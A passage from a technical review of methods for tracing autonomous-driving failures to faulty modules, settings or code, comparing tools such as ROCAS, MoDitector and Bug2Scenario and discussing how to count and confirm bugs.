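ConfVE found 1,818 distinct violations in the two systems. Only 19 were collisions, while 652 involved modules that failed, responded late or produced no useful output. The software accepts many harmful values, but these figures don't show that users are likely to choose them. Few engineers would multiply a penalty by nearly 9,000, for example. The look-ahead distance in bug 17 is stronger evidence of a defect because it was the default.

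Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the tool also does not establish which setting caused a violation. It builds new configurations from earlier ones, so a failing configuration can differ from the default in several settings. A tester could still prevent the failure by restoring a value, which corrects that installation, or by making the program reject the value, which protects everyone who uses the software.

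To show that configuration matters, the ConfVE paper reports that incorrect configurations cause 27.25% of bugs in Apollo and Autoware. The figure comes from Garcia and colleagues, who counted 136 such bugs among their 499. However, they defined the category as problems in files for compiling, building, compatibility and installation. In 79 of the 136 cases, the software would not build. Only five had a reported symptom in how the car drove. Three of these involved speed, one involved stopping and one involved the car's trajectory.

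Those five make up about 4% of the 140 bugs with driving symptoms, which is only an uncertain estimate of how often settings cause unsafe driving. The 13 configuration bugs that crashed the software might also have stopped a car on the road, and the study would not include a badly chosen value that a user corrected privately. The 27.25% figure measures a different problem, not the share of driving failures that unsafe settings cause.

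### Learned models

Perception often relies on a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights set during training. The network can mistake a pedestrian for a post even when all the code around it is correct. Replacing its output with the right answer can show that the mistake caused a collision, but not whether the mistake came from the training images, their labels, the network's design or the training process.

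Some repair methods search for the weights that contribute most to a wrong answer and adjust them without retraining the whole network. Shaw and colleagues describe uses of this approach for driving. Removing an error by adjusting certain weights doesn't show that they were its only cause, because other adjustments might work equally well. Any of these adjustments can also affect how the network classifies other images, so a repair needs testing on far more than the scene that failed.

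No trained network is right every time, so one wrong answer is weak evidence of a defect unless the requirements forbid it. The requirements need to limit more than the average error rate. Suppose a network processes ten images a second and is allowed to miss pedestrians in 2% of them, and the tracker can bridge up to four consecutive misses. If misses were independent, the probability of five in a row would be 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion. But consecutive images are similar, so a network that misses a pedestrian once is likely to miss the same person again. It could meet the 2% limit and still lose sight of someone for half a second, during which a car at 10 metres per second travels 5 metres. A useful requirement would therefore also limit the number of consecutive misses.

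## Methods for finding the component or setting that caused a failure

A tester can start tracing a failure by replaying the messages that the modules exchanged during the run and checking whether each stage did its job, given the input it received. A planner that steers into a van may be working correctly if perception never reported the van.

### Checking each stage by hand

| Stage | Question | What to compare |
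|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Did the sensors record the scene correctly? | Camera images, lidar points and satellite position with the simulator's data |
| Perception | Did it report the right objects, positions, speeds and traffic-light colours? | Reported objects with the simulator's true values |
| Planning | Given those reports, did it predict movements sensibly and choose a safe path that the car could follow? | Predicted and planned paths with the reported objects |
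| Actuation | Did its commands keep the car on the planned path? | Commands and the car's movement with the plan |

Kim and colleagues say that typical errors include a perception module placing an obstacle too far away and a planner choosing an impossible route, such as one across a river.

In an invented example, the tested vehicle is travelling at 12 metres per second when a van pulls out of a side road. The recording contains this sequence, with distances measured to the point of collision:

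- At 36 metres, the lidar detects the van.
- At 31 metres, perception reports the van in the right place but gives its speed as zero, although it is moving.
- Until 9 metres, the planner keeps the car's speed constant because a stationary van beside the lane is not in the way.
- At 9 metres, perception corrects the van's speed, and the planner immediately orders full braking.
- At 7.8 metres, the brakes take effect.

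Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 12 metres to stop, so it hits the van at about 26 km/h. Sensing, planning and actuation all responded reasonably to their input, so the most likely cause is the wrong speed from perception. The tester can confirm this by rerunning the scenario with the correct speed.

Real recordings are much harder to read. Wan and colleagues report that experienced members of their team often needed half a day or a full day to understand one, even with good visualisation software. The modules can produce more than 100 messages a second, and a single planned path can contain over 1,000 numbers.

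Researchers have developed few methods to reduce this work. Shaw and colleagues searched for papers on debugging driving systems published between January 2015 and February 2025. They screened the 2,000 most relevant of 6,641 results, and only 15 papers met their criteria. Two of these were the studies of past bugs by Garcia and colleagues and by Chen, Huai and colleagues. The other 13 dealt with ways of diagnosing or repairing failures. The list omits DiaVio, a diagnosis tool from 2024. The literature on testing is much larger. Wan and colleagues cite a survey that found more than 30 testing papers in leading conferences and journals over four years.

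Some of the 13 papers describe ways to make manual diagnosis easier. In a 2016 paper, Minnerup and colleagues describe saving a component's complete internal state at the moment of failure, so that a developer can reload it and step through the code line by line. Most of the other papers describe a method without releasing the program, according to Shaw and colleagues, so a tester who wants to use such a method may have to write the program.

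### Replacing components with ideal versions

Wan and colleagues built a tool that reruns a failed scenario with some of the driving system's modules replaced by ideal versions. The simulator supplies the true objects in place of perception and the car's true position in place of localisation. For prediction, the tool uses the paths that the scenario file assigns to other road users. For control, the simulator moves the car exactly along the planned path. Nobody has an ideal planner, so the tool identifies planning failures by elimination:

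1. It replaces everything except the planner. If the violation still occurs, it reports planning as the cause.
2. Otherwise, it restores the original modules and replaces perception, prediction, control and localisation one at a time, in that order. It reports the first module whose replacement removes the violation.
3. It then looks for a single output that developers should examine. For planning, this is the first planned path that breaks a rule. For any other module, it is the last output from which correct behaviour would still have prevented the violation.

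To find that last output, the tool corrects the module from halfway through the run onwards. If this prevents the violation, the tool tries a later starting point, and if not, an earlier one. Each rerun halves the range, so ten reruns are enough for a recording with 600 outputs. The car is never in exactly the same place at the same time in two runs, so the tool matches outputs by the car's approximate position, speed and acceleration.

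The following invented failures show what the tool would report. In each, the tested vehicle travels at 10 metres per second and should stop behind a stationary lorry.

- **A:** The planner ignores stationary vehicles.
- **B:** Control brakes half a second late, which adds 5 metres. The planner allows a gap of 4 metres.
- **C:** Perception places the lorry 3 metres too far away, and control brakes 0.3 seconds late, which adds another 3 metres. The planner allows a gap of 4 metres.
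- **D:** The errors are the same as in C, but the planner allows a gap of only 2 metres.

| Replaced with an ideal version | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Collision | Collision | Collision | Collision |
| Everything except planning | Collision | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Perception only | Not run | Collision | Stops 1 m short | Collision |
| Prediction only | Not run | Collision | Not run | Collision |
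| Control only | Not run | Stops | Not run | Collision |
| Localisation only | Not run | Not run | Not run | Collision |
| Reported cause | Planning | Control | Perception | None |

The answers for A and B are right, but the tool misses the late braking in C and both errors in D.

A tester can resolve D with four more runs and C with five. The tester starts with ideal versions of everything except planning, then puts back one real module at a time. In D, real perception and real control each cause a collision on their own, which identifies both errors. In C, neither does, so the collision required a combination of errors. A fifth run, with only control replaced by its ideal version, would then show that the late braking was part of that combination.

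### Perfect scores on eight bugs

Wan and colleagues tested their tool on Apollo 7.0 in the LGSVL simulator. They used keywords and manual reading to find fixes for driving failures among 9,711 code changes that Apollo's developers had accepted. They could reconstruct only six of these failures as scenarios, and they added two from an earlier testing project, for a total of eight real bugs.

The tool identified the right module and a relevant output for all eight bugs. This is weak evidence of how well it distinguishes between modules, because seven of the bugs were in planning and one was in perception. Always choosing planning would have given the right module in seven cases.

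The researchers therefore also deliberately added errors, such as missed objects, wrong speeds and wrong steering commands. The tool identified the right module every time. It also found the right output in every case except one of the control errors, where its answer was off by less than a second. This test covers more modules, but it is easy in one respect, because the researchers added the errors to the modules' output messages, which are what the tool replaces.

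The tool took 2 to 4 minutes for each real planning bug and 17 minutes for the perception bug. It is quicker for planning because it can stop after one rerun and check the planned paths directly.

In one case, where Apollo had stopped for two obstacles outside its lane, the researchers continued the search into the code. They used the Tarantula formula to compare the lines that the planner executed when it produced the bad plan with those it executed in a similar run without a violation. This narrowed the search from about 400,000 lines of code to 53, which included the check for whether the car had enough room to pass. The check used the same safety distance in every situation. Tarantula works better here than on a whole drive because the tool has already identified which call to the planner went wrong.

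### Assumptions behind component substitution

The tool assumes that only one component caused the violation. Wan and colleagues defend this assumption with a figure from Waymo, whose cars had driven up to 18,000 miles without a disengagement, which is when the automated system stops driving. If a given bug appears less than once in 18,000 miles, two independent bugs should appear together less than once in 324 million miles.

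That argument suits a mature system in ordinary traffic better than research software in scenarios that a fuzzer has made difficult. The errors may also not be independent. Heavy rain, for example, can make a pedestrian harder to detect and lengthen the braking distance, exposing weaknesses in perception and control at the same time.

The ideal controller can create a different mistake. Suppose the planner outputs a turn too sharp for any car. The real car runs wide and hits a kerb, but the simulator can still move the car along the planned path. The violation disappears, so the tool rules out planning and may then report control as the cause. Testers can prevent this by checking that each planned path stays within the car's steering and grip limits before they rule out planning.

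The ideal prediction module also works only if the tester knows in advance where other road users will go. In reactive traffic, their movements depend on the tested vehicle, so a path saved from the failed run may be wrong in the rerun.

### Changing the scene, then the settings

Component substitution identifies a module but not a badly chosen setting within it. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, describe a tool that looks for such settings as well as for the object that triggered the failure. It works in four steps:

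1. It rebuilds the accident in a simulator from the recorded positions of the tested vehicle and other road users.
2. It leaves the driving system unchanged and alters the scene, for example by moving a vehicle, changing its speed or removing a building. A search program looks for the smallest change that prevents the accident, and favours objects that are close to the car and in front of it.
3. It compares the modules' messages in the accident run with those in the accident-free run. The module whose messages change first is the main suspect.
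4. It restores the original scene and alters only that module's settings, again looking for the smallest change that prevents the accident.

The altered settings must leave the car's earlier movement almost unchanged. Otherwise, the search could "prevent" every accident by keeping the car parked.

ROCAS compares two messages by calculating the share of their contents that differs, from 0 for identical messages to 1 for completely different ones. Suppose two planning messages contain the same lane number, but one of their four path values differs. The lane number scores 0 and the path scores 0.25, so the message scores their average, 0.125. Small differences occur even between repeated runs, so ROCAS looks for a sudden rise in the score.

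Feng and colleagues tested the tool on 144 published accident cases, which they grouped into 12 types. The driving systems were Apollo and LAV, a research system that won a CARLA driving competition in 2021. ROCAS found a relevant setting for ten of the types, including these:

| Failure | Change to the scene that prevented it | Change to a setting that prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo treats a slow car as stationary and hits it | Car's speed raised from 0.98 to 1.2 m/s | Speed below which an object counts as stationary lowered from 0.99 to 0.5 |
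| Apollo stops for two vehicles with enough room between them | One vehicle moved by 5 cm | Safety distance at the side reduced from 0.6 to 0.2 |
| LAV brakes in a roundabout because it mistakes a red lorry for a red light | Lorry removed | Braking threshold raised from 0.1 to 0.2 |
| LAV stops for the wrong traffic light | Light changed from red to green | Braking threshold raised from 0.1 to 0.9 |

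The diagnosis in the first case is convincing because the car's speed was just below the threshold at which Apollo would have treated it as moving. The second case involves the same setting that Wan and colleagues found by substituting components and comparing code, so two different methods support that diagnosis.

The last case is much less convincing. LAV brakes when a neural network's estimate of the need to brake exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the car would also ignore a real red light that the network rated at 0.8. Changing the threshold prevents the accident, but a more likely root cause is that the network cannot identify which light applies to the car's lane.

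Feng and colleagues tested the altered settings on 200 slightly changed versions of the original runs, and the cars completed more of their routes than before. These runs resemble the accidents, so they are a poor test of whether the new values cause problems in other situations. The researchers note that ROCAS can help tune a setting but does not fix the underlying problem, and that a person must still work out why the setting mattered.

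### What ROCAS can miss

ROCAS found no setting for the remaining two types, which account for seven of the 144 cases. In one, other vehicles hit Apollo from the side or from behind. In the other, LAV had no possible route to its destination and drove into kerbs or vegetation. Feng and colleagues attribute both to missing features, which changing a setting cannot add. ROCAS could still identify the object involved in each collision.

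The share of successful cases is higher than ten out of twelve, but three types account for 116 of the 144 cases, so the number of different problems is closer to 12 than to 144.

Narrowing the search to one module matters because each attempt requires a simulation. Feng and colleagues counted 1,114 settings in Apollo, fewer than the 1,943 in the ConfVE study. Each of the four main modules has 5% to 20% of the 1,114. When the researchers searched all the modules together, they found no responsible setting within 12 hours.

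The reconstruction can also leave out the cause. ROCAS obtains other road users' positions from the driving system's messages. If perception never detected a pedestrian, those messages don't include the pedestrian, so the replay omits the pedestrian too. If the failure occurred in a simulator, a tester can avoid this by using the simulator's record of the scene.

Simpler methods can identify the road users that contribute to a failure. In a paper that Shaw and colleagues reviewed, Arcaini and colleagues remove other vehicles one by one, leaving each out if the failure still occurs. In *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) estimate how much each vehicle affects the chance of a violation. For example, if a collision occurs in 60% of runs with a vehicle and 10% of runs without it, that vehicle's average effect is 50 percentage points.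 They use these estimates to decide which vehicles a fuzzer should change next. The estimates do not identify a defective module, but a scenario with fewer vehicles is easier to diagnose.

### Generating failures in which only one module errs

Wan's and Feng's tools start from an existing failure. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the tester choose a module, then uses a fuzzer to find collisions in which only that module makes a significant error. Wang and colleagues tested it on Pylot, an open-source driving system, in CARLA.

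MoDitector measures errors separately for each module:

- For perception, it compares the reported boxes around objects with the true ones, and gives nearby objects more weight.
- For prediction, it compares the predicted paths with the real ones after shifting the real ones to allow for perception's error.
- For planning, it checks whether the planned path runs into any object at its predicted position.
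- For control, it compares the car's position and speed with the plan.

The shift in the prediction measure keeps the program from counting the same error twice. If perception places a van 1 metre too far left and prediction carries that error forward without adding to it, the error comes only from perception.

A collision qualifies if the chosen module is the only module that exceeds its error limit in the half-second before impact. When a run does not qualify, MoDitector scores it and favours scenarios in which the chosen module makes large errors, the other modules make small ones and the car comes close to hitting another object.

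In three-hour runs on four road situations, MoDitector found an average total of 217 qualifying collisions. The paper gives a total of 79 for the best existing fuzzer, but the fuzzer's figures for the individual situations add up to about 85. By module, MoDitector's collisions were 75 for prediction, 72 for planning, 55 for perception and 14 for control.

Wang and colleagues then reran the collisions, correcting the chosen module's output from its first error in the final half-second onward. This prevented 89% of the collisions attributed to perception, the same share of those attributed to prediction, and all of those attributed to planning or control.

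The results for perception and prediction support the diagnosis, because the researchers supplied the correct output and changed nothing else. The 100% result for planning and control is much weaker evidence, because the researchers used immediate braking as the correct output for those modules, and braking can also prevent a collision that began with a perception error.

The short window is another weakness. Half a second of braking at 6 metres per second squared shortens the distance a car travels by only 0.75 metres, so most of these collisions must have been slow or only just avoidable. In the fatal Uber collision in Arizona, perception first misclassified the pedestrian 5.2 seconds before the impact, so a tool that examined only the last half-second could miss the errors that mattered most.

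### How often several modules err

MoDitector discards every collision in which several modules exceed their limits, and such collisions are common. In a preliminary study, Wang and colleagues ran two older fuzzers on Pylot for six hours each. Of the collisions they found, 47 of 98 with AV-Fuzzer and 190 of 265 with BehAVExplor did not qualify as a failure of any single module. The researchers explain that several modules had usually made errors before these collisions.

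This casts doubt on the single-cause assumption behind component substitution, at least for Pylot, but does not disprove it, because some of the errors may have had no effect. When the researchers added random errors of up to 50% to the boxes that perception reported, only 19% of previously successful runs failed. Errors of up to 1 metre in the predicted paths caused failures in 45% of runs. A large error in a recording is therefore a reason to test a module, but not enough to conclude that the module caused the failure.

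### Diagnosis from an accident recording

A tester cannot always rerun the scenario, because the failure may have happened on a real road or the simulator's version may no longer be available. ACAV, which Sun, Poskitt and colleagues published in 2024, analyses recordings of accidents instead. According to Shaw and colleagues, the tool first uses the map, the detected objects, the predictions and the plans to discard the parts of a recording unrelated to the accident. It then applies safety specifications to the remaining frames to find the events that contributed to the accident, and lists them in the order they occurred.

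A developer who knows that only the last 6 seconds of a 60-second recording matter has to examine 60 frames instead of 600 if the recording has ten frames a second. A safety specification might require that the planned path never put the car where another vehicle is predicted to be at the same moment. If a plan breaks that rule 2 seconds before a crash, the developer can start by examining that plan.

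A breach of a specification is weaker evidence than a successful rerun, because the car might have crashed even with a safe plan at that moment, for example if the brakes responded late.

### Language models and recordings from heavy vehicles

DiaVio (2024), by Lu, Tian and colleagues, uses large language models to diagnose safety violations from simulation tests. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues point out that both DiaVio and ROCAS need a scenario that can be rerun. They wanted a method for driverless mining trucks that works from what is available after an incident: a short written report, one recording of several gigabytes and the source code.

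Written reports can mislead an investigation. The time they give may be several minutes after the problem began, and some include the reporter's own theory of the cause. In early experiments, a single language-model agent tended to adopt such theories or settle on the first plausible explanation. The system that Seegers and colleagues built for Volvo Autonomous Solutions tries to prevent this:

1. An agent separates the observed symptoms from the reporter's theory.
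2. Conventional programs and language models find the right part of the recording and condense it into a timeline and a summary of each subsystem's state.
3. Up to five agents analyse this evidence independently. One builds a tree of possible causes, for example, and another follows the code that produced each message. Only one agent sees the reporter's theory, and it must look for evidence both for and against it.
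4. The system merges similar explanations. It ranks them by the quality of their evidence and by how many agents reached them independently.

The researchers tested the system on 12 past incidents and hid the known corrections from the agents. For comparison, they gave the same language model and tools to a single agent.

| Result | Several agents | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Right module among the top three explanations | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
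| Right file among the top three | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Right function among the top three | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Right file in the top explanation | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Median cost per incident | $8.69 | $0.94 |

The multi-agent system located the code more precisely in four incidents and less precisely in two. If the two arrangements were equally good, a split at least this favourable would occur about a third of the time, so the advantage is uncertain. The extra cost of about $8 is small compared with the cost of an engineer's time.

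### Finding the right file for the wrong reason

Two engineers who knew the corrections also judged the explanations from the system with several agents. One accepted at least one of the top three explanations in nine incidents, and the other in four. In three incidents, the system named a module or file that the correction had changed, but neither engineer accepted its explanation. In another, both engineers accepted an explanation that did not name any of the 17 corrected files.

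One incident shows why the reporter's theory of the cause needs separate treatment. A truck sometimes drove onto a ramp edge that its software should have treated as a forbidden drop. The reporter noticed that the truck briefly exceeded its speed limit and blamed the speed control. The actual defect was in another component, which searched for impassable ground only below a certain speed. Briefly exceeding the limit switched the search off, so the truck no longer detected the edge.

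All three explanations from the single agent followed the reporter's theory. In the other system, an agent that had not seen the theory found the defect, but its explanation ranked only third because no other agent reached the same one. The reporter's theory was useful in a different incident, where only the agent assigned to examine it produced an explanation that both engineers gave the highest rating.

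The timeline can help even when every explanation is wrong. Both engineers judged that it at least narrowed the search to the right area in eight of the 12 incidents. However, they already knew the causes, which may have made the relevant events easier to recognise.

The system does not test its explanations by rerunning the incident. It can also miss a cause that leaves no unusual value in the recording, such as a message that a module failed to send. Seegers and colleagues suggest generating a simulated scenario from each explanation as a next step. A tester could then correct the suspected cause and see whether the failure disappears.

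### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the tester needs | What it identifies | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual checks | Recorded messages and true positions | The stage that first went wrong | A person's judgement |
| Component substitution | A repeatable simulation and control over the modules' messages | A component and one of its outputs | The failure disappears when that component is ideal |
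| ROCAS | A repeatable simulation, the modules' messages and adjustable settings | A triggering object, a module and a setting | The failure disappears when the setting changes |
| MoDitector | A simulator and the outputs of every module | New failures in which one chosen module errs | Error measurements, then reruns with corrected outputs |
| ACAV | A recording that includes the modules' messages | Events that contributed to an accident | Breaches of safety specifications |
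| DiaVio | A simulation that can be run again | A diagnosis of a safety violation | A language model's analysis |
| Seegers and colleagues | A written report, one recording and the source code | Ranked explanations and code locations | Agreement with the recording and between agents |

The methods that rerun the scenario provide the strongest evidence, but they need the most access. Component substitution and ROCAS require separate modules, so neither can find the responsible part of an end-to-end system, though ROCAS could still find the object that triggered the failure.

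A tester can combine these methods. With a recording and a working simulator, it makes sense to shorten the recording first and use the manual questions or a language model to choose one or two suspects. The tester can then check them by component substitution in a few reruns. Searching hundreds of settings is worthwhile only when the responsible module is known and its code appears to work as intended.

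The answer also depends on which misbehaviour the tester investigates. In bug 17, Autoware's look-ahead distance setting made the car cut across a kerb and hit a fence. If the tester applies component substitution to the collision, replacing perception with an ideal version might prevent it. The tool would then report perception as the cause and never test control, which uses the faulty setting.

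ROCAS could make a similar mistake. If it prevented the collision by removing the fence, the car would cut across the kerb in both runs. The messages might therefore be nearly identical when the steering went wrong, and comparing them would not identify control as the cause.

Investigating the lane violation avoids both problems. Replacing the control component with an ideal one keeps the car in its lane, while replacing perception does not, so component substitution would identify control as the cause. When a run contains several kinds of misbehaviour, the tester should therefore begin with the earliest.

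## Counting bugs and confirming them by repair

When testers trace the failures from a campaign, they often find that many share a cause. In DriveFuzz's six-hour comparison, for example, the fuzzer found an average of 19 misbehaviours with the driving score and 10 without it, but these came from only three bugs. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the score helps find more bugs. Kim and colleagues also ran each version of the fuzzer only three times, starting from a seed that had already revealed one of the three bugs.

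The number of failures can rise while their variety falls. BehAVExplor, by Cheng and colleagues, looks for new driving behaviour as well as violations. With Apollo driving straight through a junction without traffic lights, it found an average of 63.6 violations of 9.4 kinds in 12 hours. When they removed the part that looks for new behaviour, the average rose to 68.8 violations, but of only 6 kinds.

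### One bug under several oracles

Bug 28 in the DriveFuzz table is that Behavior Agent cannot plan a new path after it misses a point on its route. In some scenarios the car hit something while trying to get back, and in others it crossed a lane marking, depending on where it was and what was nearby.

Of the 30 bugs in the two driving systems, 14 are listed with more than one kind of misbehaviour. A tester who counted each kind separately would report 47 bugs. Treating all collisions as one bug would undercount them, because 24 of the 30 bugs caused collisions.

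Every bug that caused a lane violation also caused a collision. Kim and colleagues still advise keeping the lane check, because it and the collision check detected the same bugs in different scenarios.

### How grouping rules split and merge bugs

To count bugs, a tester has to decide which failures belong together. These five invented failures come from three defects:

| Failure | Place and time | What happened | Oracle report | Defect |
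|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Junction A, 12 s | Going straight, the car hits a crossing van | Collision | Planner ignores vehicles in other lanes |
| 2 | Junction A, 16 s | Turning right, it cuts the corner and hits a fence | Collision | Look-ahead distance too large |
| 3 | Junction B, 40 s | Turning right, it cuts the corner | Line crossing | Look-ahead distance too large |
| 4 | Junction B, 44 s | Turning left, it hits a crossing van | Collision | Planner ignores vehicles in other lanes |
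| 5 | Junction C, 25 s | Going straight, it hits a crossing van | Collision | Perception misses the van |

Common grouping rules sort them differently:

| Rule | Groups | Bugs merged | Bugs split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same oracle report | 1, 2, 4, 5 / 3 | All three | Look-ahead |
| Same place and time | 1, 2 / 3, 4 / 5 | Planner and look-ahead | Planner, look-ahead |
| Similar trajectory | 1, 5 / 2, 3 / 4 | Planner and perception | Planner |
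| Same mechanism in traffic | 1, 4, 5 / 2, 3 | Planner and perception | None |
| Same defect | 1, 4 / 2, 3 / 5 | None | None |

Grouping failures by place and time or by trajectory gives the correct total of three, but puts the wrong ones together. A plausible total therefore doesn't prove that the groups are right.

*SimADFuzz* (Yang, Zhou and Chen, 2024) groups violations by place and time, counting them as "unique violations" only if they differ by more than 10 seconds or 30 metres. In six hours of testing InterFuser, a research driving system, the fuzzer found 35: four collisions, 20 lane violations and 11 cases of a stuck car. The paper's summary of what happened contains only eight descriptions, four covering the collisions and four covering the other 31 violations.

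A defect that makes the car cross a solid line in every right turn would be counted again at each new junction, so a fuzzer that covers more of the map would get a higher count. The four fuzzers in the comparison rank in the same order for unique violations (35, 26, 18 and 3) as for the share of the map that the tested vehicle visited (61%, 25%, 14% and 3%). Some of SimADFuzz's advantage may therefore come from finding the same defects in more places.

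The order in which the tester examines failures can also change the number of unique violations. Suppose three violations occur at the same time in their runs, at 0, 25 and 50 metres along a road. A program that starts with the first violation keeps it, discards the second as a duplicate and keeps the third, so it reports two unique violations. If it starts with the second, it discards the other two and reports one.

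BehAVExplor compares trajectories to guide its search. It sorts one-second windows of the car's movement into ten clusters and represents each run as a sequence of clusters. A run counts as new behaviour if its sequence differs greatly from earlier ones. This comparison can quickly find similar runs for a person to review, but it cannot show whether the planner or perception caused a car to drive into a van.

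For their final count, Cheng and colleagues grouped the violations of each rule by hand, according to what the car did and why. By the paper's averages, 20 runs of 12 hours each produced roughly 1,200 violations, which they reduced to 16 patterns. These may not be 16 separate bugs, because one defect could cause several patterns. For example, the same defect could explain why Apollo does not slow down for nearby vehicles when it changes lanes and why it does not abandon a lane change when a vehicle is close. Sorting by rule first can also count one bug under two rules. In one pattern, Apollo hits the edge line while overtaking and may remain stuck between two lanes, which would also stop it from reaching its destination.

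Grouping failures by mechanism can also split one bug into several. An error in the car's estimated position might make it hit a kerb at one junction and stop for a wall outside its lane at another. A reviewer without the position data would probably describe two mechanisms.

Ordinary fuzzing has similar problems. Some fuzzers group crashes by a stack hash, a short code computed from the functions that were active when the program crashed. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*, repeat earlier advice not to base comparisons of fuzzers on such shortcuts. They also recommend running enough trials for a statistical test. The researchers who first gave this advice used 30 trials, but some published studies, including the DriveFuzz comparison, have used only three.

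### Testing whether a new scenario has the same mechanism

To check whether an old failure remains after developers change a driving system, testers need the original scenario plus variants with different weather, traffic or routes that still trigger the same failure mechanism. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) investigates how to produce these variants.

The researchers started with 1,000 DriveFuzz runs on Autoware in CARLA, of which 169 triggered at least one oracle. These 169 failures had 259 labels: 150 for red-light violations, 76 for lane violations, 23 for collisions and 10 for a stuck car. In a manual audit, the researchers found that 13 failures had a different combination of labels from the one DriveFuzz recorded, and they marked 19 as uncertain. Between 137 and 150 failures had neither problem, depending on how much these two sets overlap.

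From the 169 failures they chose 30, deliberately including more of the rare types. The method then works as follows:

1. A language model uses the scenario and recorded data to describe the mechanism, for example that a vehicle partly blocks the route and the car does not slow down.
2. It suggests changes to the road users, route or weather that should keep this mechanism.
3. A conventional program converts each suggestion into a DriveFuzz scenario and checks that it can run.
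4. DriveFuzz runs it, and a person compares the video and data with the original failure.

Six language models each produced two scenarios per failure, for a total of 360. Every file had valid syntax, but only 178 scenarios triggered an oracle. In others, the vehicle reached its destination without a failure, the scenario crashed during set-up, or the recording was incomplete.

For comparison, the same six models wrote scenarios from only a summary of the original scenario and its oracle label. In one case, the original failure was a collision with a vehicle on the car's route. The scenario written from the summary and label produced a red-light violation, while the one written from the description of the mechanism reproduced the collision.

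The main comparison used one scenario from each method for every combination of failure and model:

| Result among 180 scenarios | With the mechanism | With the label only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one oracle report | 94 | 87 | – |
| Mechanism clearly preserved | 65 | 53 | 0.104 |
| Mechanism clearly or partly preserved | 99 | 80 | 0.011 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. The 6.7 percentage point increase in clearly preserved mechanisms was not statistically significant. The 10.6 point increase was significant, but it includes scenarios that kept only part of the mechanism or lacked the evidence to confirm all of it.

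The p-value makes even the second result look more certain than it is, because the test treats the 180 pairs as independent although they come from only 30 failures. If one failure is easy to reproduce, several models will probably succeed with it. Two doctoral students did the assessment, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that judgements could vary.

The results show how unreliable oracle labels are for grouping failures. Of the 94 scenarios that triggered an oracle, at most 65 clearly had the original mechanism. Failures with several labels were much harder to reproduce. The method clearly preserved the mechanism in 62.5% of scenarios based on a failure with one label, 25% with two and 5.6% with three.

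For nine of the original failures, none of the six models clearly succeeded. Cao and colleagues gave the results back to one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked it to try again for up to four more rounds. It succeeded on two failures in the first extra round and one in the second, then on none in the last two, despite 72 more scenarios. Some of the remaining cases had contradictory records. One was labeled as a collision, a lane violation and a stuck car, but the record of the run confirmed only the collision. All six models are well behind the best available in late 2026, but a stronger model would still have to work with these records.

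Variants that preserve the same failure mechanism can still fail because of different bugs. "A vehicle blocks the route and the car does not slow down" fits both a planner that ignores the vehicle and perception that never reports it. Cao and colleagues say their description does not replace debugging Autoware's modules. If developers correct the planner, some variants in the group may still fail because of perception, and a tester could wrongly conclude that the repair did not work.

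### From 520 failures to 15 causes

*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that built DriveFuzz, goes beyond failures to cover repairs. The team tested the planner of Apollo 7.0 in 20,635 scenarios and found 520 cases of hazardous behaviour: collisions, long halts and failures to complete the task.

They first sorted these by facts in the recordings, such as the vehicles' positions and speeds, the planner's error messages and whether Apollo had planned a new route. This gave 156 distinct cases, which they then studied by hand and grouped into 15 root causes.

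Two of the causes each produced both collisions and halts. One involved using a neighbouring lane to pass an obstacle, and the other moving slightly sideways within the lane. Together they accounted for 91 of the 520 failures. Grouping the failures by oracle report would have separated those with the same cause.

Grouped by cause, the largest group was 88 failures to complete a turn at a junction, and the smallest was 2 collisions with a stationary vehicle. In those two collisions, Apollo detected the vehicle reliably from about 20 metres and needed about 6.5 metres to stop, but the part of the planner that smooths the path for comfort prevented full braking. Failure counts mostly reflect how often the fuzzer creates the conditions that trigger a bug, so a dangerous bug can have very few failures.

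The researchers patched four of the 15 causes. These four accounted for 186 failures, or 36% of the total. The problems disappeared, and later tests showed no apparent side effects. The paper does not state how many reruns the researchers used to check the patches.

One of the four shows how a small numerical limit can stop a car. Apollo had to move from lane 4 to lane 1. Before a lane change, it checks that the centres of the two lanes are close enough:

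maximum distance = half the width of each lane + 0.3 metres.

For lanes 3.5 metres wide, the 0.3-metre allowance sets the limit at 3.8 metres. The measured distance was 3.88 metres, so Apollo rejected the lane change without telling the driver. A tester can check this diagnosis by increasing only the allowance.

The four diagnoses tested by patches have stronger support than the other 11. Kim, Han and colleagues chose to patch defects that they could correct with small changes. Ten of the others would have required new features or changes to the path calculations that might break scenarios that already worked. The eleventh, a failure to stop in an emergency, was a design error. The researchers consider such errors low-risk to correct, but they did not patch this one. The explanations for the remaining 334 failures were therefore not tested by repair.

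### Ranking the evidence for a bug

| Evidence, from weakest to strongest | What it adds | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The failure recurs | It was not a single accident of timing | A simulator or map error can recur too |
| The recorded data support an explanation | The tester has a specific defect to examine | Another explanation may fit the same data |
| The developers confirm it | People who know the design agree that it is a defect | They may have accepted the explanation without testing it |
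| A repair removes the failure in reruns | Changing the suspected defect changes the result | The repair may only hide the symptom |

When the DriveFuzz paper appeared, developers had confirmed 10 of its 33 new bugs, so most had reached only the second level. They had confirmed none of the 13 in Behavior Agent, though some look like clear bugs, such as waiting at a stop sign for it to turn green. The developers were still reviewing these reports, so the lack of confirmation is little reason to doubt them.

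Researchers often request a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, for bugs they find. Schloegel and colleagues examined bugs reported in fuzzing papers and found that some of the CVEs were of questionable quality. A CVE therefore needs support from the developers' response or a code change before it counts as confirmation.

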